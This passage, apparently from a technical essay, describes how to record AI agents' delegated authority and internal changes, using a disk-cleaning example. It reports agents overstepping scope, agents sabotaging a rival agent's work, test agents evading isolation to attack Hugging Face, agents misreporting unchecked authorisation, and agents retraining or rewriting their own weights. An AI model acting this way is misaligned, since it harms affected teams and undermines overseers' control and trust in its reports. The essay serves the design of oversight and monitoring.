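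The test environment left the forbidden actions technically possible, but every task had a legitimate way to finish. Agents could ask a simulated user, who refused proposals outside the scope. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three scaffolds, 6,864 runs in total.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so completing the task is no evidence that the agent stayed within scope. Reasoning effort made little difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

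In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs when the task contained planted malicious instructions. Some of the ordinary pressures reached the agent through its memory, as the note about team B's folders did. The note could therefore have caused the deletions even if its author meant no harm.

The 19.2% rate can't be assumed to apply to ordinary jobs. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong, which probably raises the rate. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they could have missed others. The tasks were also short, and agents may find it harder to keep track of scope over a long run.

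Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after adjusting for the model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because agents may ask more often in situations they already handle carefully. A real user might also approve a request without reading it properly.

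### Written scope and broader permissions

An agent may overstep because its instructions are vague. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested agents that each had a written record of their assigned resources. Two agents running on the same model each had to prepare a software release on a shared system before a deadline. Each was responsible only for its own release, but the system also let it cancel or restart the other's work.

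Kanchi defines a violation as an action that changes something and that the agent was permitted, but not assigned, to take. Ordinary code can detect violations, but only by combining the event log, which shows what an agent changed, with the delegation record, which shows who was responsible for it.

The main experiment varied three conditions. The agent's reward depended either on its own result or on how it did relative to the other agent. The prompt either listed actions against the other agent's release as options or left them out, although the tool for taking them was always available. The prompt also either stated or omitted what those actions would achieve. With the relative reward, an agent received

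R = 50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / 2

where Sᵢ is its own score and Sⱼ is the other agent's. An agent that was going to score 0 against a rival's 100 would receive 0. If it wrecked the rival's release, so that both scored 0, it would receive 50.

Kanchi ran each combination 52 times with each of three models. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent acted on the other's release.

| Reward | Action listed? | Effect stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
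|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions and written scope in every row, so neither explains the differences. Stating the scope accurately did not keep these models within it when the prompt also presented a tempting alternative. Leaving the action off the list prevented every violation in this experiment, but it may not always work. In an earlier, smaller trial in another environment, GLM-5 acted on the other agent's resources in one of ten runs even though the prompt had not listed the action.

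The disk-cleaning agent has no rival, so these rates may not apply to it. But a list of every old folder on the server, showing how much space deleting each would free, resembles the prompts that produced the most violations. The engineer should therefore be able to see which options the scaffold gave the agent, as well as which one the agent chose.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never acted on the other agent's resources in 100 runs across the two environments. About 88% of their refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% cited ownership or scope. Expected harm is a weak reason to refuse, because an agent that stops only for that reason might still delete another team's old build folders if they looked like junk. Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested.

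### How authority passes along a chain

When an agent delegates part of its job to another agent, the limits on that job can get lost. *MasDrift* (2026) describes delegation in which the goal survives every handoff but the limits are weakened, then dropped and finally violated. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent asks a helper to "delete old build folders until 40 GB is free". The helper has the right goal but hasn't been told to leave team B's folders alone.

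To prevent this, each step in the chain should pass on no more authority than the one before:

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

Here S₀ is what the engineer is entitled to do, S₁ is what the engineer delegates to the agent, and S₂ is what the agent delegates to the helper. If the engineer also administers the server, S₀ might include access to team B's folders. An agent that inherited all the engineer's access could delete those folders, so the record has to state S₁ separately. A provenance link showing that the agent acted on behalf of the engineer would not specify the limits of S₁.

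Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, turn this idea into software that checks each request. It lets an agent act on a resource only if all of the following are true:

- a person is entitled to take that action on that resource
- a valid chain of delegation leads from that person to the agent
- the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource

Each link in the chain can carry conditions, such as a time limit, a network the agent must be on or approval from several people. A link can also limit how many times agents may pass the authority on. A limit of zero would stop the disk-cleaning agent from using a helper.

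In Ibrahim and Li's example, Alice delegates work to a planning agent, which lets one agent read documents and another change code. A document contains a planted instruction to deploy the code. The reading agent may be fooled, but it can't change any code because nobody gave it that authority. This protection depends on every access being checked against the agent's authority. It also doesn't help if the agent that is allowed to change code follows the same instruction.

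Someone also has to decide what counts as a narrower scope. Team A's folders older than 14 days are a subset of those older than seven. "Folders that nobody has opened this week" could include one that is three days old, though it may sound equally cautious. Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to whoever writes the policy for each domain.

Authority should also expire, because an agent might store "I may delete team A's build folders" in memory and act on it months later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an expired permission can still lead to a tool call because nothing in the agent forces it to respect the expiry. The survey treats authority and scope as properties of each stored item and says neither should grow as the item moves through the system. The scaffold could, for example, label the note about team B's folders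 "information only". If a later summary turned the note into an instruction, that instruction would still carry no authority to delete anything.

Someone may need to withdraw authority before it expires. If permission were checked only at the start, the agent would carry on even if team A objected after the twelfth deletion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for changes in permission to interrupt running agents. Ibrahim and Li's software checks the current state of the chain each time an agent requests access. In their largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The data were synthetic and some checks took much longer than the median, but checking before each deletion looks practical.

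### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

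The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they acted on a mistaken belief that OpenAI's scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. The belief was reasonable, since their instructions said that other methods would fail and a published paper about the test described such a check. Most of the agents that joined the attack at its peak were looking for information about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct answer, with no benefit to their scores.

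To explain this, an investigator needs to know what the agents were told about scoring, what they believed and what the scorer did, as well as having a list of the agents' actions. If the disk-cleaning agent thought it would fail unless it freed exactly 40 GB, the engineer would want the same three facts.

The agents also treated one another as sources of authority. One agent recognised that its task did not cover causing unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A log of that exchange would show an approval followed by an action, which would look proper unless the record also showed that the approving agent had no right to give it.

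After some confusion over who had sent which messages, agents began signing them cryptographically. A valid signature could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not that the holder was entitled to approve anything. One agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature, and reported that it had received signed authorisation.

Other research on communication between agents separates the same questions. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can forward a reimbursement approval without being entitled to give one. *PCM* (2026) points out that verifying the sender of a message doesn't verify its claims, since the sender may have reported a failed tool call as a success. It proposes that messages carry supporting log records that the agent cannot write, and that software check whether an approval covers the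 action.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an earlier case in which agents used a permission for an unintended purpose. OpenAI had given agents shared credentials for a software package store so that they could install what they needed. In May, agents used those credentials to leave messages for each other, without exploiting any vulnerability. Because the credentials were shared, a record of which credential was used could not by itself identify the agent responsible.

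Many agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did, according to Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the evidence, and warn that this analysis probably contains errors they did not catch. They also found some of the agents' transcripts unreliable, which is a good reason to keep records of agents' authority where the agents cannot change them.

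### Should the agent know its own limits?

One view is that external access control alone should determine what an agent may do. An agent's belief that it may do something doesn't give it permission, and the incident shows that an agent can recognise a limit and ignore it. External controls that block the action work whether the agent is confused, deceived or determined to continue.

Kanchi's results support this view. In a second environment, two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and both needed the same shared slot. Kanchi ran 40 trials per model under three conditions: with no defence, with a program that blocked any action on the other agent's incident, and with a smaller model that approved or rejected each action. Without a defence, the three models acted on the other agent's incident in 3, 27 and 24 runs. Both defences reduced this to zero. Without a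 defence, two of the models also caused the other agent to miss its deadline, in 15 and 14 runs. With either defence, each did so in at most one run.

The blocking program could do this only because someone had written down which incident belonged to which agent. Ordinary permissions had allowed all of these actions. External control therefore doesn't remove the need to record delegated scope, and many agents have no such control. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four popular frameworks for building agents came with no means of confining them, and the fourth had only a partial one.

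External control also doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm within its scope. In Kanchi's experiment, an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take the slot from the other agent. Neither defence blocked this, and it once made the other agent miss its deadline. The disk-cleaning agent could likewise delete an old team A folder that held the only copy of something important, and a record that the deletion was authorised would still be accurate.

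Also giving the agent a description of its limits helps mostly when it reaches them. If the server refuses a deletion, an agent without one might treat the refusal as a fault and look for another way to delete the folder. An agent told that team B's folders are outside its scope can leave them alone, report that it freed only part of the 40 GB, or ask someone entitled to decide. It can also plan better from the start, because it won't count on space it isn't allowed to free.

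Neither a description of an agent's scope nor access control is enough alone. Kanchi's agents had a clear description of their scope, and some still went beyond it. Access control can stop them, but an agent may still not know whom to ask or may not report honestly that the job is unfinished. OpenAI's response to the incident includes isolating models more strongly and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible.

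The authoritative record of scope should therefore be stored outside the agent, like the other protected fields of a self-model. The agent should get a current copy before it plans and whenever the scope changes. If the copy and the original differ, the software that checks the agent's actions should use the original.

### What to record about authority

| Field | Disk-cleaning example | Who fills it in |
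|---|---|---|
| Grantor | The engineer, with the basis for the engineer's authority over team A's folders | The identity and access systems |
| Instruction | The engineer's exact words | The scaffold |
| Delegated scope | Delete team A's build folders older than seven days | The engineer, before the job |
| Onward delegation | Not allowed | The engineer, before the job |
| Expiry and revocation | Expires when the job ends; not revoked | The engineer, with the access system recording any change |
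| Technical permission | Delete any folder on the server | The access system |
| Options presented | The folders and tools listed in the prompt | The scaffold |
| Agent's stated scope | For example, all 23 folders, citing the note for three | The agent, before the first deletion |
| Authority for each action | The instruction for 20 folders, none for three | Code that the agent cannot change |
| Requests for approval | None | The scaffold, with the identity and authority of anyone who replies |

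The authority for each action needs its own entry because one job can include both authorised and unauthorised actions. Code can fill in this entry reliably here because it can check team, folder type and age. If the engineer had written "clear out anything that is obviously junk", the right entry for many folders would be "unclear", and the agent should ask before deleting them.

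## Recording changes inside the agent

The day before the note about team B's folders arrived, the engineer could have tested the disk-cleaning agent and correctly written that it leaves other teams' folders alone. By the day of the job, this was probably no longer true, even though the agent had the same weights, instructions, tools and delegated scope, and nobody had decided to change its behavior.

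Some agents are now designed to change between jobs. Claude's Dreaming feature lets agents review earlier work and learn from mistakes between sessions, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*. The research system in *SIA-W* first revises its own scaffold, then trains its own weights on feedback from the task. A description of such an agent needs a date and a version, because it may be true only of the version tested.

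### Five layers of change

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers and scores each from 0 to 1 on four properties. The first two layers come from training before release. The third is the agent's written description of itself, the fourth is its stored memory, and the fifth covers changes to the weights during use.

| Layer | Effect on later behaviour | Speed of change | Reversibility | Visibility | Difficulty of control |
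|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training in values and conduct | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes during use | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The last column comes from the formula

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

where μ is the speed of change, c the effect on later behaviour, r the reversibility and o the visibility. The self-description changes fastest but is the easiest layer to control, because people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. Memory is harder. A reviewer can read the note about team B's folders without knowing how strongly it will affect the next job.

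The ranking depends on these scores, which Tallam chose for illustration and did not measure. If nobody could inspect an agent's memory and its visibility fell to 0.15, memory would score 1.82, twice as high as weight changes.

Tallam's five layers also leave out the tools and the code around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts both as parts of the agent. If an update made the deletion tool follow shortcuts into other teams' folders, the disk-cleaning agent would act differently even though none of the five layers had changed.

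### Why restoring the old version may not be enough

Changes in one layer can spread to another. Tallam tested this with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be concise and decisive. Under the edited version, the agent received repeated requests for fast answers with few caveats, and it could save those requests to memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

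A second model read the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix, and scored how decisive they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 for the original agent and 7.0 under the edited description, with or without the memories. After the restoration it was 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5-point shift, or 68%, remained.

The experiment was small, and Tallam did not compare the agent with one that had collected the same requests under the original description. The agent may have been doing what its users had asked, in which case the edited description left no lasting trace of its own. Either way, anyone who read only the restored description would have been wrong about how the agent behaved.

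The engineer could make the same mistake by deleting the note and assuming that the disk-cleaning agent was back to normal. If the agent had saved a closing report to memory, that report could still mislead it on the next job. The engineer needs a list of everything the agent stored after reading the note, and has to test the agent again after the clean-up.

### Which agent the self-model describes

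Whether the agent changed when the note arrived depends on what counts as the agent. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on AI identity, distinguishes five possible boundaries: a single conversation, the weights, all the copies running at once, the model family across versions, and the character the model presents.

Most of these would leave out the note. The weights and the model family stayed the same. The conversation in which the agent deleted the folders began two days after the note arrived, so nothing changed within it. The change shows up only if the boundary includes the agent's memory. For an engineer who has to predict what the agent will do, the most useful boundary includes everything that can alter its actions, which means the model and its whole scaffold.

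When several agents share a model, a change to the weights affects all of them. Each agent's self-model should therefore refer to a shared record of weight changes and keep its own record of the agent's other internal changes.

The agent should not choose the boundary. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to identify with a different boundary can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal, so choosing a boundary is itself an internal change. Models' preferences are also a poor guide to which boundary makes sense. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* repeated one of the first paper's experiments using logically contradictory self-descriptions, and found that models can settle on those too.

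### A coding agent that replaced its own model

An agent can also change its weights while doing ordinary work. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which a coding agent maintained an application, and copies of the same model ran both the agent and the application. The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented, and at first it got every test query wrong.

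The model was Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries and ended the request with "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." The request did not mention training. The agent could reach the application's code, testing and training tools, the model's weights and the system for deploying a new model.

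The agent decided that the model was causing the errors, trained it on kelp and deployed the new version. That version then ran the application and every future copy of the coding agent.

This did not happen every time. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. The more capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Agents were less reliable at completing the whole update. Training was a sensible idea in Irregular's setup, because the language was invented and no model could have known it. The experiment is good evidence that a routine request can lead an agent to replace its own model, but it can't show how often this happens in real companies.

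Any self-description written before the update could now be wrong. The entry for kelp would be out of date, and entries unrelated to kelp might be too. Irregular had planted invented personal details in the training data, and the new model could reproduce an email address, a home address and an access key without seeing the source again. Searching the agent's memory files would not have found these details.

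Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate even if nobody has approved the combination. Tallam recommends separating "authorization to act from authorization to become", so that an agent's scope covers changes to itself as well as to the outside world. The coding agent's instructions specified a result but not whether the agent could replace the model to get it.

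Removing the training tools would not rule out such changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could write an edit to its weights, test it up to 20 times, and submit or withdraw it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that in eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

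A log of training runs would contain none of these edits. A record of the weights themselves would.

### Logging a model that updates itself

Storing every version of a large model would take an enormous amount of space. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes instead storing a short fingerprint of each version and a measure of how much its behaviour has changed.

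The fingerprint after update t is

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

where W is the weights, B is the data used in the update and ‖ joins items together. Each fingerprint includes the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones. Nagaraj demonstrated this by slightly altering the third of ten versions, which changed all eight fingerprints from the third onwards. An auditor who holds only the latest fingerprint can therefore detect the alteration.

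A fingerprint shows that the weights changed but not whether it matters, since a trivial change alters it as completely as a large one. To measure the effect on behaviour, Nagaraj uses a fixed set of test inputs that the model's owner and an outside auditor choose before release. After each update, the software compares the old and new probabilities of each possible output:

δₜ = Σᵢ Σ_y pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) ln[pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) / pₜ(y | xᵢ)]

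Here xᵢ is a test input and y is a possible output. The result is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the agent must decide, in one test input, whether to delete another team's folder. If the old version always keeps the folder and the new version keeps it only 10% of the time, that input adds ln(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3.

The size of a change to the weights is a poor substitute for this measure. Nagaraj made pairs of equally large changes to a small model in different directions, and one had about 2.3 times as much effect on behaviour as the other. In work that The Rio Times also describes, MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

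The software keeps the log short by writing an entry only when the total of δ since the last entry passes a threshold. Over 500 simulated updates, a model that never changed produced no entries, a slowly changing one produced 29, and a quickly changing one produced 128.

A separate running total catches gradual drift:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

κ is an allowance for normal change. Suppose κ is 0.01 and the alarm is set at 0.2. Updates of 0.03 would each look harmless, but ten in a row would set off the alarm. In Nagaraj's simulations, the alarm came within seven updates of the start of a hidden drift, and it never went off in 150 long runs without one.

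These tests used a model with only 24 adjustable numbers, so they check the mathematics but provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a language model. The sum of all the δ values measures the total change along the way, so a model that changed and then changed back would have a high total even though its behaviour was the same as at the start. Nagaraj also proves that tests of limited precision will always miss changes that are small enough, and concludes that such logs reduce the need to inspect the model directly but cannot replace direct inspection.

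The method has a bigger gap for an agent, because the fingerprint covers only the weights and so would have been the same before and after the note arrived. The scaffold would also have to fingerprint the instructions, memory, tools and code, and the tests would have to run on the whole agent with its current memory.

### Can a model notice a change in itself?

Fingerprints and tests would matter less if the agent could report its own internal changes. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so it has no earlier version of itself to compare with, but it might still detect that something in its current processing is unusual.

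*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested this by altering models' activations while they worked. To represent shouting, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one.

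The models often answered before the injected concept had affected anything they wrote, so in those cases they could not have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets this condition, is accurate, and depends on the state it describes. Lindsey also requires the model to represent internally that it is in that state, but did not test this directly.

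*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model. It counted a model as able to detect injections only if the model reported them more often when a concept had been injected than when none had.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Detected real injections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Released version, stronger injection | 39% | 0% |
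| Released version, weaker injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| Before training as an assistant | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |

The early version reported real injections as often as the released one, but it reported them just as often when there were none, so its answers didn't show whether an injection had occurred. Macar and colleagues traced the released model's ability to tell the two cases apart to internal features that push it to answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features that suppress these default features.

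An engineer can therefore learn a lot from a "yes" but almost nothing from a "no". Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has changed the agent, and the agent detects such changes as well as Gemma detected the weaker injections. A "no" would lower the probability of a change only to 47%.

Detection also depended on how the model was prompted. When Macar and colleagues asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that explaining to a Qwen model how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to an earlier injection from 0.3% to about 39%, with almost no increase in false alarms. An agent at work would not normally get such a prompt.

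Macar and colleagues improved this ability by training one small addition to Gemma's activations. The addition raised detection of concepts not used in training by about 75 percentage points and caused no false alarms.

There is also some doubt about what these experiments measure. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injections could make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general, which looked like detection in a yes-or-no test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for this with factual questions and found almost no shift, though injections did change the answers to some confusing questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can notice an injection without knowing what was injected, and then guess a common word. Such a warning would still give an engineer a reason to check the version record.

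The more serious problem is that an injection is unlike the changes agents undergo. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter injections in training. An injection disturbs a model whose weights are intact, whereas retraining changes the weights the model would need to notice the change. The note about team B's folders causes no such disturbance, because the model processes it as ordinary text in the prompt.

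Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a changed model might accept the change as its own. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply, and the model called it an accident afterwards. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

Reports about internal changes also shift with other content in the prompt. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, asked three open models to predict how they would answer if researchers steered their activations towards a named emotion, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers from steering towards a different emotion, such as anger. All three models' predictions were slightly closer to the correct answers when the prompt had no examples, but closer to the wrong ones when it had four wrong examples. The shift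 was small, at most about 14% of the possible range, and it nearly disappeared when the models had to correctly identify where the examples came from.

An agent's memory could have the same effect. If it contained several old reports that the agent left other teams' folders alone, the agent might repeat that description after it stopped being true. Guo and colleagues' specially trained models did describe their behaviour correctly after it had drifted, but they were asked about a particular cue and did not have to notice that anything had changed.

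### Version records and behavioural retests

An external version record shows which part of the agent changed and when, even if the agent didn't notice. It doesn't show what effect the change had. A behavioural retest, which runs the same test jobs before and after, can measure the effect but doesn't identify its cause.

| Change | Version record | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The note enters memory | New memory version, everything else the same | Team B's folders deleted in 9 of 10 runs, compared with none before |
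| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions | New version of the instructions | Probably no difference |
| The agent retrains its model | New fingerprint for the weights | Better results on the task, and other effects only if the tests cover them |
| A provider alters a hosted model but keeps its name | No change | A difference, if the tests cover it |

The last case is a reason to repeat the tests on a schedule as well as after recorded changes.

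Retests need many runs to catch rare effects. If a change made the agent delete another team's folders in 5% of jobs, ten test runs would miss it 60% of the time, and the engineer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Retests also cover only what somebody thought to include. A standard set of cleaning jobs on a server that held only team A's folders would have shown no change when the note arrived.

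The version record can help with both problems because it shows where to look. In this case, it would show a new note naming three folders that belong to another team. The engineer, or ordinary code, could then compare runs with and without the note on a copy of the server, while team B still has its folders.

Testing every new memory this way would be impractical. Before the agent does something irreversible, the scaffold could instead withhold untested memories or require a test. For lower-risk work, the agent could use untested memories straight away.

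### What to record about internal changes

Each entry in the self-model should name the agent version it describes. When part of the agent changes, code should mark the entries that might depend on that part as untested, so that the agent doesn't rely on results from before the change. In this example, the entry is that the agent leaves other teams' folders alone.

| Field | Disk-cleaning example | Who fills it in |
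|---|---|---|
| Boundary | This agent's model, instructions, memory, tools and scaffold code | The engineer |
| Versions before and after | A fingerprint of each part, with only memory different | The scaffold |
| Content of the change | The full text of the note | The scaffold |
| Source | The message that the note summarises, and its author | The scaffold |
| Who made the change, and with what authority | The agent saved the note under a general permission to write to memory | Code that the agent cannot change |
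| Entries now in doubt | "Leaves other teams' folders alone", untested since the note arrived | Code that the agent cannot change |
| Measured effect | Team B's folders deleted in 9 of 10 test runs with the note and none without it | Test software outside the agent |
| Later items that depend on it | The closing report, if the agent saved it to memory | The scaffold |
| Reversal | Note and report removed, with the results of a new test | The engineer and the test software |
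| Agent's own report | "I have not noticed any change", stored as a claim | The agent |

The authority field should have stricter requirements for some changes than for others. An agent may save dozens of notes in a day, too many for a person to approve each one. Replacing the model is rarer and much harder to assess afterwards, so it can wait for a person's approval. Fan and colleagues recommend this approval for every model that has rewritten itself.
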